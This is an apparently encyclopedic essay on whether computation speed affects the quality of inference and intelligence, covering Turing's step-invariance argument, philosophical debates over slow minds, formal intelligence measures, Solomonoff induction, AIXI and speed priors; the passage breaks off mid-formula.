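# Processing speed and intelligence: how the rate of computation affects the quality of inference

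## Steps, seconds and what a faster machine changes

Processing speed is the number of elementary operations that a computer, a brain or any other information-processing system carries out in a second. Researchers in computer science, psychology and the philosophy of mind have long asked whether a system that computes faster also reasons better or only reaches the same conclusions sooner. People conflate speed with intelligence in everyday English when they use "quick" to mean clever and "slow" to mean dull. Computer scientists have mostly treated the two as separate, because their basic model of a computation is a sequence of operations with no measure of how long each one takes. In that model, the quality of a conclusion depends on which operations the system performs, and their speed matters only if another factor is added, such as a deadline.

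The word "inference" can cause confusion because discussions of AI use it in two senses. In logic, statistics and philosophy, an inference is the drawing of a conclusion from evidence, and induction is the kind of inference that goes from past data to future data or unseen cases. Engineers use the same word for running a trained model. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, uses the engineering sense, defining "AI inference" as the use of a trained model to make predictions and perform tasks on new data. Legal texts mix the two meanings. Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes both obtaining outputs and deriving models from data in the "capability to infer". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition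 of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in a passage on autonomy, mention only the outputs. So when a chip maker advertises faster inference, it is claiming that a trained model's output appears sooner, not that the output follows any better from the evidence.

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; the USCC glossary splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". Engineers usually quote a model's speed in tokens per second. The machine performs a great many elementary operations to produce each token.

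### Counting the steps and timing them

A step is one elementary operation of a computation, and the number of steps is the computation's work. What counts as elementary depends on the machine. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) notes that many computers could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, while others could do only simple operations such as writing down a 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* measures an algorithm's running time in basic steps, and what counts as a basic step again depends on the model of the machine. Step counts are therefore comparable only between computations on the same kind of machine.

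Suppose the clerks in an accountant's office prepare tax returns, each with twenty receipts and a ten-line form. They can check the receipts in any order, but the first line of the form depends on all the checked receipts, and each later line depends on the figure above it. Checking a receipt or filling in a line counts as one step and takes a clerk one minute, so a single clerk needs thirty minutes for the thirty steps. Twenty clerks can check all the receipts in the first minute, but then nineteen of them sit idle for ten minutes while the other fills in the form. They need eleven minutes in total, and so would a hundred clerks. The return has a serial depth of eleven, which is the number of steps that must be done one after another, however many clerks there are.

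Latency is the time from a question to its answer, in this case from starting a customer's return to completing it. Throughput is the total output per unit of time across all customers. If each of the twenty clerks takes a different return, the office completes forty an hour and every return takes thirty minutes. If all twenty work on one return at a time, latency falls to eleven minutes, but throughput falls to five or six returns an hour.

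The computation rate is the number of steps carried out per second. A single figure for it can mislead, because the rate can be raised either by running more steps at once or by making each step faster. Suppose a clerk takes eleven minutes to process a tax return. Hiring more clerks increases the number of returns processed per hour, but each return still takes at least eleven minutes. Clerks who work twice as fast finish each return in five and a half minutes. The headline figures for AI chips are high largely because they add up the operations of many units working in parallel.

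### The same program at any speed

Turing's paper uses a simple machine to show why speed alone cannot change a conclusion. A wheel with three positions makes a third of a turn once a second. Someone outside can stop it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in the third position. Turing describes the machine with a table that gives the next position for every combination of current position and lever setting. The table leaves out how long each step takes, so a wheel that moved once a century would have the same table and pass through the same positions in the same order.

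The point generalises to any digital computer. Write sₙ for the complete state of the machine after n steps, iₙ for the input at that point, and f for the table. Then

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ, iₙ).

The starting state and the first input settle s₁; s₁ and the next input settle s₂; and so on up to the step at which the program halts with its answer. No quantity in seconds occurs anywhere in the chain. The rate settles only when each state arrives. A machine that does R steps a second, one at a time, finishes a program of N steps after

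T = N / R

seconds. If the program throws dice, as some of Turing's computers do, the throws count as part of the input, and the argument goes through for any given series of throws.

A program of 10¹² steps takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, on a machine that runs 10⁶ steps a second, and 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on one that runs 10⁹. Both machines produce the same answer, but if the user needs it within an hour, only the faster one finishes in time. After an hour the slower machine has done 3.6 × 10⁹ steps, less than half a percent of the program, and may not have produced anything usable. Meeting the deadline requires about 2.8 × 10⁸ steps a second. Any faster machine also meets it, so for this purpose a machine that runs 10¹² steps a second is no more useful than one that runs 10⁹.

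Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", one suitably programmed digital computer could do the work of all the others. He included Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical design that nobody completed. It would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's day. Turing's view has changed little since. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that physical time plays no role in models of digital computation, which count steps regardless of how long each one takes. They connect this with a puzzle about what a conscious computer would experience if somebody paused it for 1,000 years. There is a related dispute over whether a thinker that slow would be intelligent at all.

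Yet when Turing restated his question about thinking machines, he asked whether a computer could play his imitation game after "suitably increasing its speed of action". In the game, a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. Speed matters in this game because a human interrogator asks the questions, and Turing imagined the questioning lasting five minutes.

### Where the rate gets back in

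The argument assumes that the program and its input stay the same, that there is enough memory, that the program doesn't check a clock, and that nobody needs the answer by a particular time. Real systems often break one of these conditions.

The condition on the input is easy to break without noticing. Turing's wheel starts in its first position, and someone pulls the lever after five seconds. At one click a second, the wheel has made five clicks and stands in the third position, with the lamp lit. At two clicks a second, it has made ten and stands in the second position, with the lamp dark. Both wheels follow the same table, but because the pull was timed in seconds, they received the signal at different steps. The same problem arises for any machine that takes readings from the world.

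The output of some programs depends on how fast the machine runs. A chess program instructed to play the best move it has found after ten seconds will examine more positions on a faster machine and may choose a different move. The dependence is less obvious in a program that runs on several processors and uses whichever result arrives first, but its output can also change when one processor speeds up relative to another.

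Memory differs from the other conditions on the list because too little of it can stop a program however fast the machine runs. Speed then helps only if the program can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, using extra steps to make up for the missing memory. People and machines often do the opposite and store results to save steps. In an example from *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), someone who has memorised the multiplication table finds a product with one lookup instead of four steps of repeated calculation. The paper argues that a system appears more intelligent the faster it responds, and that fast responses come from stored results. If so, a short latency is poor evidence of a high computation rate, because the system may have had very few steps left to do.

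Leaving aside memory and deliberate changes to the program, the rate of computation can affect how good a conclusion is, or whether one is reached at all, in three ways. There may be a deadline, the world may change during the computation, or the computation may be too long to finish.

A deadline doesn't change the answer a program computes, but it makes a late answer useless. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore has to decide how to treat computation time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) argues that a usable measure must account for the computation time of both the agent and its environment, and describes two ways to treat the agent. The tester can give it unlimited time and adjust its score for the resources it uses, or give it a fixed computation budget and count the reward it earns within that budget. A slow machine can lose marks under the first method even if its answer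 is identical to a fast machine's, and under the second it may run out of time before it reaches the answer.

In a changing world, what matters is an agent's speed relative to its surroundings. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up by the same factor and there is no external clock, Hutter finds "no net effect at all". Similarly, a chess program plays the same game if its processor, its opponent and the tournament clock all run a thousand times slower. If only the agent speeds up, it can compute more between observations, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from limited information. If only the environment speeds up, the agent is in effect slowed down, because it gets more new information per action and has less opportunity to process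 it. This can even be an advantage, as in Hutter's example of a person with very slow colleagues, who would get more done if those colleagues answered sooner.

A computation may take too long to finish even with no deadline and a world that stands still. Euclid's algorithm tests whether two 400-digit whole numbers share a factor by taking repeated remainders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an upper bound of five times the base-ten logarithm of such a number, or about 2,000 remainders. But finding the factors of a single 400-digit number by trial division may require trying every candidate up to its square root, which is about 10²⁰⁰ divisions. At 10⁹ divisions a second, that takes 10¹⁹¹ seconds. The universe is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ seconds old (converted from the figure in milliseconds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

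No conceivable increase in speed would close a gap of that size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* suggests that physics prevents a step from being shorter than the shortest measurable interval, which physicists conjecture to be the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A machine that did one division per interval would still need more than 10¹⁵⁶ seconds to finish trial division. Mathematicians have better methods, but according to the encyclopedia, it is highly unlikely that any combination of existing equipment and algorithms could factor certain numbers of about 400 digits.

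The benefit of a faster machine therefore depends heavily on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If each division counts as one step, a thousandfold increase in speed lets trial division handle numbers six digits longer in the same time, while Euclid's algorithm can handle numbers with a thousand times as many digits.

### A longer program in the same time

In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy takes little computation, and a faster machine that already has it plays no better. A perfect chess program is also easy to describe, because it just searches every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter points out that no machine we could build would finish the search. When a program would take too long to run, people usually approximate it. Actual chess programs stop the search early and estimate who is ahead. A faster machine can search deeper in the same thinking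 time, so the program will usually play better.

Strictly speaking, this is a different computation from the one the slow machine ran. It takes more steps, and those extra steps produce the better moves. Most claims that speed makes a system smarter are of this sort, because they involve using a faster machine to run a longer computation. They are consistent with the invariance argument. Extra steps can help in principle, since the time hierarchy theorem shows that a machine can solve some problems with more steps that it cannot solve with fewer. But the theorem concerns what some program could do with those steps. As Hutter says, more computation leads to better decisions only if the decision procedure uses it well, and on realistic learning problems many procedures stop improving before reaching the best possible result.

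Faster hardware lets a language model either answer sooner or write more before answering, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, and an engineer doubles the number of tokens it produces per second. If the length stays the same, users get the same quality of answer in half the time, which is roughly what companies sell as a "fast mode". If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens in the old time, its answers may improve. In a test that reports only accuracy at a fixed waiting time, this improvement would seem to come from speed. The engineer could check by running the 10,000-token version on the old hardware. It would take twice as long, but any gain in accuracy should still appear.

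## Whether a very slow thinker would be intelligent

Two machines running the same program on the same inputs will give identical answers even if one is a million times slower. The slow machine will need 11.6 days for what the fast one does in a second. Many people would hesitate to call the slow one intelligent, and those who have tried to define intelligence disagree about whether that hesitation is justified. Some define intelligence by the conclusions a system reaches, regardless of speed, while others define it by how well a system copes with its surroundings or how much it achieves with limited means, in which case speed can matter.

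### Dennett's case for speed

In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature has to work out what matters in its surroundings before they change. One that is too slow to do this can't fend for itself, and Dennett refuses to call it "practically intelligent", however complex it is. The speed needed depends on how fast the important events happen. In a universe where they unfolded a hundred times slower, an intelligence could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing, but in our universe the same slowed intelligence would be "worse than moronic".

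Dennett reaches this point through *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that a flat brain could not be intelligent, because in two dimensions five things cannot all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answers that the signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be interconnected to any degree, but the waiting would make it too slow to steer a creature through a world like ours.

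Dennett also discusses a pair of machines like the two above, and imagines the slow one as beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a moving body through the real world. For that reason, he says, we may call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a critical speed, since slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense".

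This is persuasive about coping, and the word "practically" limits it to coping, but we may mean more than coping by intelligence. Dennett mentions patients with a form of Parkinson's disease and asks whether they are demented or "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal", adding that the condition cripples them either way. His question is still sensible, which it wouldn't be if intelligence were only keeping up with one's surroundings, because we already know that these patients can't keep up. Dennett's view also implies that if the world around people sped up enough, they could lose their intelligence without any change in their brains.

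### The Chinese Room at different speeds

Dennett was writing against the Chinese Room argument, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines himself in a closed room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that they take for a Chinese speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, whether a person or a computer runs it.

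Dennett thinks that people accept this conclusion partly because they confuse it with the claim that no digital computer could control behaviour as swift and intelligent as ours. He rejects Searle's claim as incoherent but believes the one about speed might be true. A correct program can still be useless if it runs too slowly, like missile-defence software that takes a thousand times too long to work out an interception. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel electronic machines of the day. He also speculates that neurons might compute with the molecules inside them, in which case no chip could simulate a neuron in real time. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that the results would spread through the cell too slowly to be useful, and Dennett concedes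 that this line of argument is "very likely forlorn". He was still prepared to bet a considerable sum that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain controlling it.

Dennett agrees with Searle that the right program is not enough for a mind, but he thinks the missing requirement is speed. In his view, a suitably programmed computer that is fast enough to control a body "literally has a mind".

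Searle thought speed makes no difference. Dennett reports that Searle was willing to grant that silicon chips might match a brain's behaviour in real time, but wrote in a letter that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". Searle replied to Dennett's chapter in a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, complaining that Dennett had turned a point about meaning into one about consciousness, and that he assumed that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them. The second complaint seems fair. If the man in the room worked a million times faster, so that his answers came at the pace of conversation, he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, Searle's example of what he lacks. Showing that the fast room could control a body doesn't answer Searle, because he denies that control is evidence of understanding.

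Another reply is that slowness changes our impression of the room but not the process inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who borrows an analogy from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong because the hand moves far too slowly to make waves that the eye can detect. Pinker argues that Searle has likewise slowed the computation until we no longer think of it as understanding.

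The analogy supports Pinker less clearly than he suggests. The waves from a hand-held magnet are the same kind of wave as visible light but have a much lower frequency, so whether we call them "light" depends on whether we use the word for the whole spectrum or only for the band we can see. We can likewise use "understanding" and "intelligent" broadly or narrowly. Pinker's reply is also hard to reconcile with Dennett's. If slowness only makes the room seem not to understand Chinese, then the slow room may understand it, whereas Dennett's reply requires the slow room to lack something that a fast computer has.

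Tim Maudlin, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, disagrees with Dennett. He holds that being extremely slow does not rule out thinking, and that Searle's claim was about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would learn nothing about our own ability to understand the languages we speak. That seems right about understanding, but it doesn't answer Dennett's point about coping, because humans would still cope well enough in their usual surroundings.

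### Speed inside a mind and speed outside it

In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), the philosopher Peter Suber asks whether mind depends on baud rate, by which he means the speed at which information passes between neurons, circuit elements or people. He imagines replacing every nerve signal in a brain with a penny that someone carries on foot from one pail to another, where the pails might be light years apart. The pattern of exchanges stays the same as the brain's, and Suber asks whether there would still be a mind.

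Suber finds precedents both for and against the idea that a mind could survive being slowed down. A slow processor runs the same software as a fast one and does the same work. But an inflated balloon shrinks when the air inside it cools, because its size depends on how fast the molecules move. If we could turn down a brain's speed, the mind might carry on unharmed, fade gradually, or stop suddenly at some speed. The balloon, though, shrinks because the air outside has stayed warm. In a sealed room where all the air cooled together, a slack balloon would keep its size. The example therefore concerns relative speed, which makes it weaker evidence for an absolute threshold.

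Suber's argument about gaps is stronger. Signals take time to travel between neurons, and we don't notice the delays. In the mind made of pails, each delay might last for centuries. Suber suggests that this mind wouldn't notice them either, because it consists of the exchanges, and nothing else is there to notice. In a note from 2000, he added that the mind could then be "just as sharp, only slower". For a digital machine, this follows from the invariance argument, as long as the machine can't read a clock.

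Suber then distinguishes an external baud rate from an internal one. The external rate is the speed that helps a creature survive in its changing environment. The internal rate is the speed of exchange among neurons or bits that is enough, along with other conditions, for a mind to exist. Dennett was concerned with the external rate. Suber reasons that if Dennett is right that a slower world could contain slower intelligences, then there is no minimum internal rate, and the pennies and pails could be an intelligence. Most of the natural world could also qualify, since its parts constantly exchange information. But Suber thinks a natural mind of this kind is extremely improbable, because so few of the possible patterns of exchange would support intelligence.

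The distinction removes much of the disagreement between Dennett and Maudlin. Dennett's slow machine fails because it lacks external speed, while Maudlin denies that thinking needs any particular internal speed, and they can both be right. The distinction doesn't settle whether a minimum internal rate exists. Dennett's argument shows that a slow creature could cope in a slow world. Someone who separates coping from having a mind, as Searle does, could accept this and still hold that consciousness requires physical processes of a certain absolute speed. Suber gives no evidence for or against such a threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone would test for one. Whether it exists doesn't matter for the quality of reasoning, because the people carrying pennies would reach the same conclusions as the brain whether or not their system was conscious.

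Information can be hard to understand if it arrives too quickly or too slowly for the mind receiving it. A person who read a book at one word a year would not understand it, but Suber attributes this to the speed our brains are used to, and thinks a slower mind might follow the story perfectly well.

### Definitions with and without a clock

Computer scientists have proposed definitions that give intelligence a score. The best known of those that leave out computing time comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, an agent π is any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment μ is a rule that gives the next observation and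 reward in the same way. The two take turns, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, which may never exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded reward. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one of 10 bits counts for about a thousandth and one of 20 bits for about a millionth.

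This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the definition is also hard to turn into a test, because no program can compute K exactly.

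The formula gives higher scores to agents that learn in fewer turns, however long they compute between turns. In one of Legg and Hutter's sample environments, an agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) on turn k if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that receives nothing until turn 3 and alternates from then on gets a total of 1/4. One that starts alternating only at turn 11 gets about 1/1,000.

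Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of their definition of intelligence because they consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include resource limits. They argue that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

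The word "superfluous" overlooks the fact that slowness puts real agents at a disadvantage. It doesn't in this formalism, because the environment waits until the agent acts. The formalism could include a clock if each turn lasted a millisecond and "do nothing" counted as an action. A machine that needs a second to decide would then do nothing for about 1,000 turns, and one that needs a million seconds would do nothing for about a billion. The two machines would no longer follow the same rule from histories to actions, and the slower one would score lower in environments that change while it is thinking. Whether they are the same agent therefore depends on whether doing nothing counts as an action.

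José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe brought in physical time with their anytime intelligence test of 2010. Hernández-Orallo had earlier devised the C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. It grades the questions by a kind of complexity that includes the running time of the program behind the pattern, so time affects a question's difficulty but not the score for answering it. In the anytime test, the examiner places the agent in a series of environments for a limited number of seconds each. Rewards lie between −1 and +1, and the environments are balanced so that an agent acting at random can expect zero. In its simplest form, the score for a session of τ seconds is the average reward over the n turns that the agent completes in that time:

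v(τ) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an intelligence test that would work for very slow systems as well as very fast ones. The environments become harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, and the sessions grow longer as the test proceeds. It is called an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any point and use the score so far as an estimate. A slow agent doesn't fail outright, but it needs longer sessions before it has a meaningful score.

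Another approach makes efficiency part of the definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, defends a rule of this type, which we can write as

intelligence = B / R,

where R stands for the resources used and B for "optimisation power" in bits. If one outcome in 2^B is at least as good as the one the system achieved, it has B bits. Forty bits therefore means hitting a target that a random choice would hit about once in a trillion attempts. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of the post to which Yudkowsky was adding, mentions another possible divisor, the amount of optimisation that went into the system beforehand.

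The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation power by resources makes little sense, and proposed describing how output depends on each of several inputs instead. Yudkowsky admitted that the division is "very naive". A mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion have the same ratio, yet he thinks the second is probably better designed. The ratio can also fall as a system improves. If tripling the hardware only doubles the optimisation power, the ratio drops by a third. But Yudkowsky didn't want to ignore resources altogether, since natural selection would then look as intelligent as human engineers, who could do far better if they had its 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He would accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

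### The two machines under each definition

Suppose a quick machine carries out 10¹² operations a second and a slow one 10⁶. Each decision takes 10¹² operations, so the quick machine makes one every second and the slow one makes one every 11.6 days. Each decision achieves 40 bits on either machine.

| Standard | Quick machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, environment waits | Υ | the same Υ |
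| Anytime test, ten-minute session | average over 600 turns | no turn completed |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Bits per second | 40 | 0.00004 |
| Practical intelligence in our world | possible | none where events outrun it |
| Practical intelligence in a world a million times slower | possible | possible |

The machines earn the same reward in every environment, so they would tie in universal intelligence under any weighting of the environments, not just the one based on Occam's razor.

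The result of the anytime test depends on when the examiner stops. If the environments wait for each move and take no time themselves, the slow machine's score after τ seconds equals the quick machine's score after τ/10⁶ seconds. The slow machine needs about 19 years to complete the 600 turns that the quick machine completes in ten minutes, and its average is then the same as the quick machine's was after ten minutes. With sessions of unlimited length, both averages would converge to the same value, if they converge at all.

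Yudkowsky's ratio can't be calculated until someone decides what to count as a resource. The machines use the same number of operations, so they tie if operations are the resource, but the slow one scores a millionth as much if seconds are. If energy is the resource, the result is different again and depends on the hardware. Economists combine different inputs using market prices, but Yudkowsky points out that this only leaves the valuing to someone else. His partial ordering works better here. If the machines differ only in how long they take, the fast one ranks higher because it can do whatever the slow one does and finish earlier.

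The verdicts differ because the definitions rest on different assumptions about whether the environment changes while the thinker is working and whether taking longer counts against the thinker. Speed is irrelevant to judging whether a machine's conclusions follow from its evidence, but it matters when choosing a machine to drive a car, and Dennett's standard or a timed test suits that purpose better.

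Ignoring time also affects which agent counts as ideal. The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and the evidence so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI at any speed, because it relies on K, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, accurately calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible.

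## What universal induction and search cost

AIXI, the ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's definition, makes predictions using a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts how any sequence of data will continue, assuming only that some program could describe the source. Solomonoff proved that the method makes few mistakes, but no computer can carry it out, and the computable substitutes that keep most of its generality need an enormous number of steps.

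### Weighing every program that fits

Write the data as a string of bits, x, and fix one universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Programs are strings of bits too. A program p with a length of |p| bits gets the weight 2^(−|p|), and the weight of the data is the sum

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

over all programs whose output begins with x. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the predictor divides the weight of the data with a 1 added by the weight of the data so far. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, traces the method to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits, together with Occam's razor and Bayes' rule for updating probabilities.

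Suppose only two programs reproduce the data. Program A is 10 bits long and outputs a 1 next, while program B is 15 bits long and outputs a 0. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the rule gives the 1 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is a 0 instead, A no longer fits the data and only B is left.

The guarantee concerns data from a probability distribution μ that some program can compute. K(μ) is again the length in bits of the shortest such program. For each new bit, take the difference between the probability under Solomonoff's rule and the true probability under μ, and square it. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of these squares, over an endless run of data, is less than

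ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant,

where the constant depends on the choice of universal computer. For a source with a 1,000-bit description the total is about 693, leaving the constant aside. The predictor can therefore expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most 69,300 occasions, even if the data never end.

On random data, even someone who knew μ would make mistakes. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, bounds the extra mistakes that come from not knowing it. If the informed predictor expects to make L mistakes, the universal one can expect at most

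H + √(4LH + H²)

more, where H is at most ln 2 × K(μ) if μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). For a 100-bit source, H is about 69. When the informed predictor makes 10,000 mistakes, the universal one makes up to about 1,740 more, an excess of 17%. When the informed predictor makes a million, the excess is below 2%. If the source isn't random at all, L is zero and the universal predictor makes fewer than 139 mistakes in total.

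These bounds are measured in observations and don't limit how many steps the predictor takes between one observation and the next. Hutter set that question aside when he wrote that, apart from its computational aspects, sequence prediction "could be viewed as essentially solved".

### A sum that nobody can finish

To calculate M(x), a machine has to find every program that prints x. It can run all programs side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn, and add a program's weight to the total when that program prints x. The total rises toward M(x). But some programs run for a trillion steps before they print anything, and others run forever without printing anything. No general test can distinguish the two kinds, so nobody can say how much weight is still missing from the total.

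In the example, suppose that a third program, only 5 bits long, has been running without printing anything. If it prints the data on its next step and continues with a 0, it adds 32 times A's weight, and the probability of a 1 falls from 97% to 3%. A machine a million times faster would reach that step sooner, but the same doubt would remain about programs that had still printed nothing. AIXI has the same problem when choosing actions. Hutter notes that a program can produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on the right one, but "one can never be sure" that it has done so, and the convergence is extremely slow.

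One way to reduce the computation is to consider fewer hypotheses. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, suggests mixing the forecasts of, say, 1,000 commercial programs for predicting the stock market. If one of them is close to the truth, the mixture should still make money, even though nobody knows which one it is. Under Hutter's bound, if all 1,000 start with equal weight and one of them is always right, the mixture makes at most 13 mistakes. The mixture takes 1,000 times as much computation as a single program, which is feasible, but the guarantee doesn't hold if none of the 1,000 is correct. Even with a restricted set of hypotheses, the exact calculation can be intractable, as it is for many Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

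### An agent with limits on time and length

Hutter made AIXI computable by limiting the programs it considers to those of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Before each decision, the resulting agent, AIXItl, runs all of these programs. Each one proposes an action and rates it by estimating the reward still to come, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating.

A program could win every time by giving itself a very high rating, so AIXItl admits a program only if a formal proof of limited length shows that it never overrates itself. To find these proofs, AIXItl searches once through all strings of that length before the agent starts, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings. After that, each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps.

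Running every program of up to 50 bits (about six characters of text) for up to a million steps each takes about 10²¹ steps per decision, or 36 years on a machine that does 10¹² steps a second. A machine 1,000 times faster needs 13 days, but raising the limit to 60 bits increases its time to more than 36 years.

In return, the chosen action has a rating at least as high as any admitted program could offer. But each of those programs runs for only a microsecond, while AIXItl spends 36 years matching the best of them. This works only if the environment waits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a more desirable agent, one that uses t steps and is at least as intelligent as any other agent using t steps, but notes that it may not exist. AIXItl can also miss good programs within its limits, because a program that never overestimates its prospects may still lack a short proof of this.

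### Discounting slow programs

Hutter reports that simply replacing Solomonoff's weights with time-limited versions fails for AIXI but is suitable for predicting sequences. One family of such weights builds on a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which combines a program's length with its running time. If program p takes t steps to print the data, its Kt cost is

|p| + log₂ t.

Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one more bit of length. A speed prior is a rule for weighting hypotheses that gives more weight to programs that are fast as well as to those that are short. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it under the name S_Fast alongside a variant of their own, S_Kt. The variant is the simpler of the two:

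S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost. Schmidhuber's prior is, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

Suppose the 10-bit program A takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) to print the data, and the 15-bit program B takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand).

| | Program A | Program B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kt cost | 30 | 25 | B is cheaper |
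| Solomonoff's weight | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 32 to 1 for A |
| Weight in S_Kt | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | 32 to 1 for B |
| Weight in S_Fast | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | tie |

If these are the only two programs that fit, the probability of a 1 is 97% under Solomonoff's rule, 3% under S_Kt and 50% under S_Fast. The three rules use the same data and the same logic of updating, and differ only in how much they penalize running time.

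The factor of two in S_Fast comes from the procedure Schmidhuber used to define it, which works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so A gets the 2²⁰ steps it needs in phase 30, and B gets its 2¹⁰ in phase 25. In every phase in which a program finishes, it contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|). Length therefore counts twice, because longer programs get fewer steps per phase and so finish in a later phase, and because each contribution includes the factor 2^(−|p|).

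The phases also put a known limit on the error, which Solomonoff's sum lacks. After k phases, the weight still missing from S_Fast is at most 2^(−k), so the machine can stop once that limit is small enough. In the example, 45 phases are enough to find S_Fast to within 1%. By Filan and colleagues' count, these take about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 days at 10⁹ steps a second, though A and B alone would run in about a millisecond. S_Kt converges far more slowly, because very long programs that run quickly keep adding weight. Its bound after k phases is about 2/k, and the same 1% accuracy could take 6.5 billion phases, each with more than twice the work of the one before.

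### How well speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues' main result concerns S_Kt. It applies when some program can estimate the true probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. After n observations, the expected loss from predicting with S_Kt exceeds the loss L of someone who knows the source by at most

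2D + 2√(LD),

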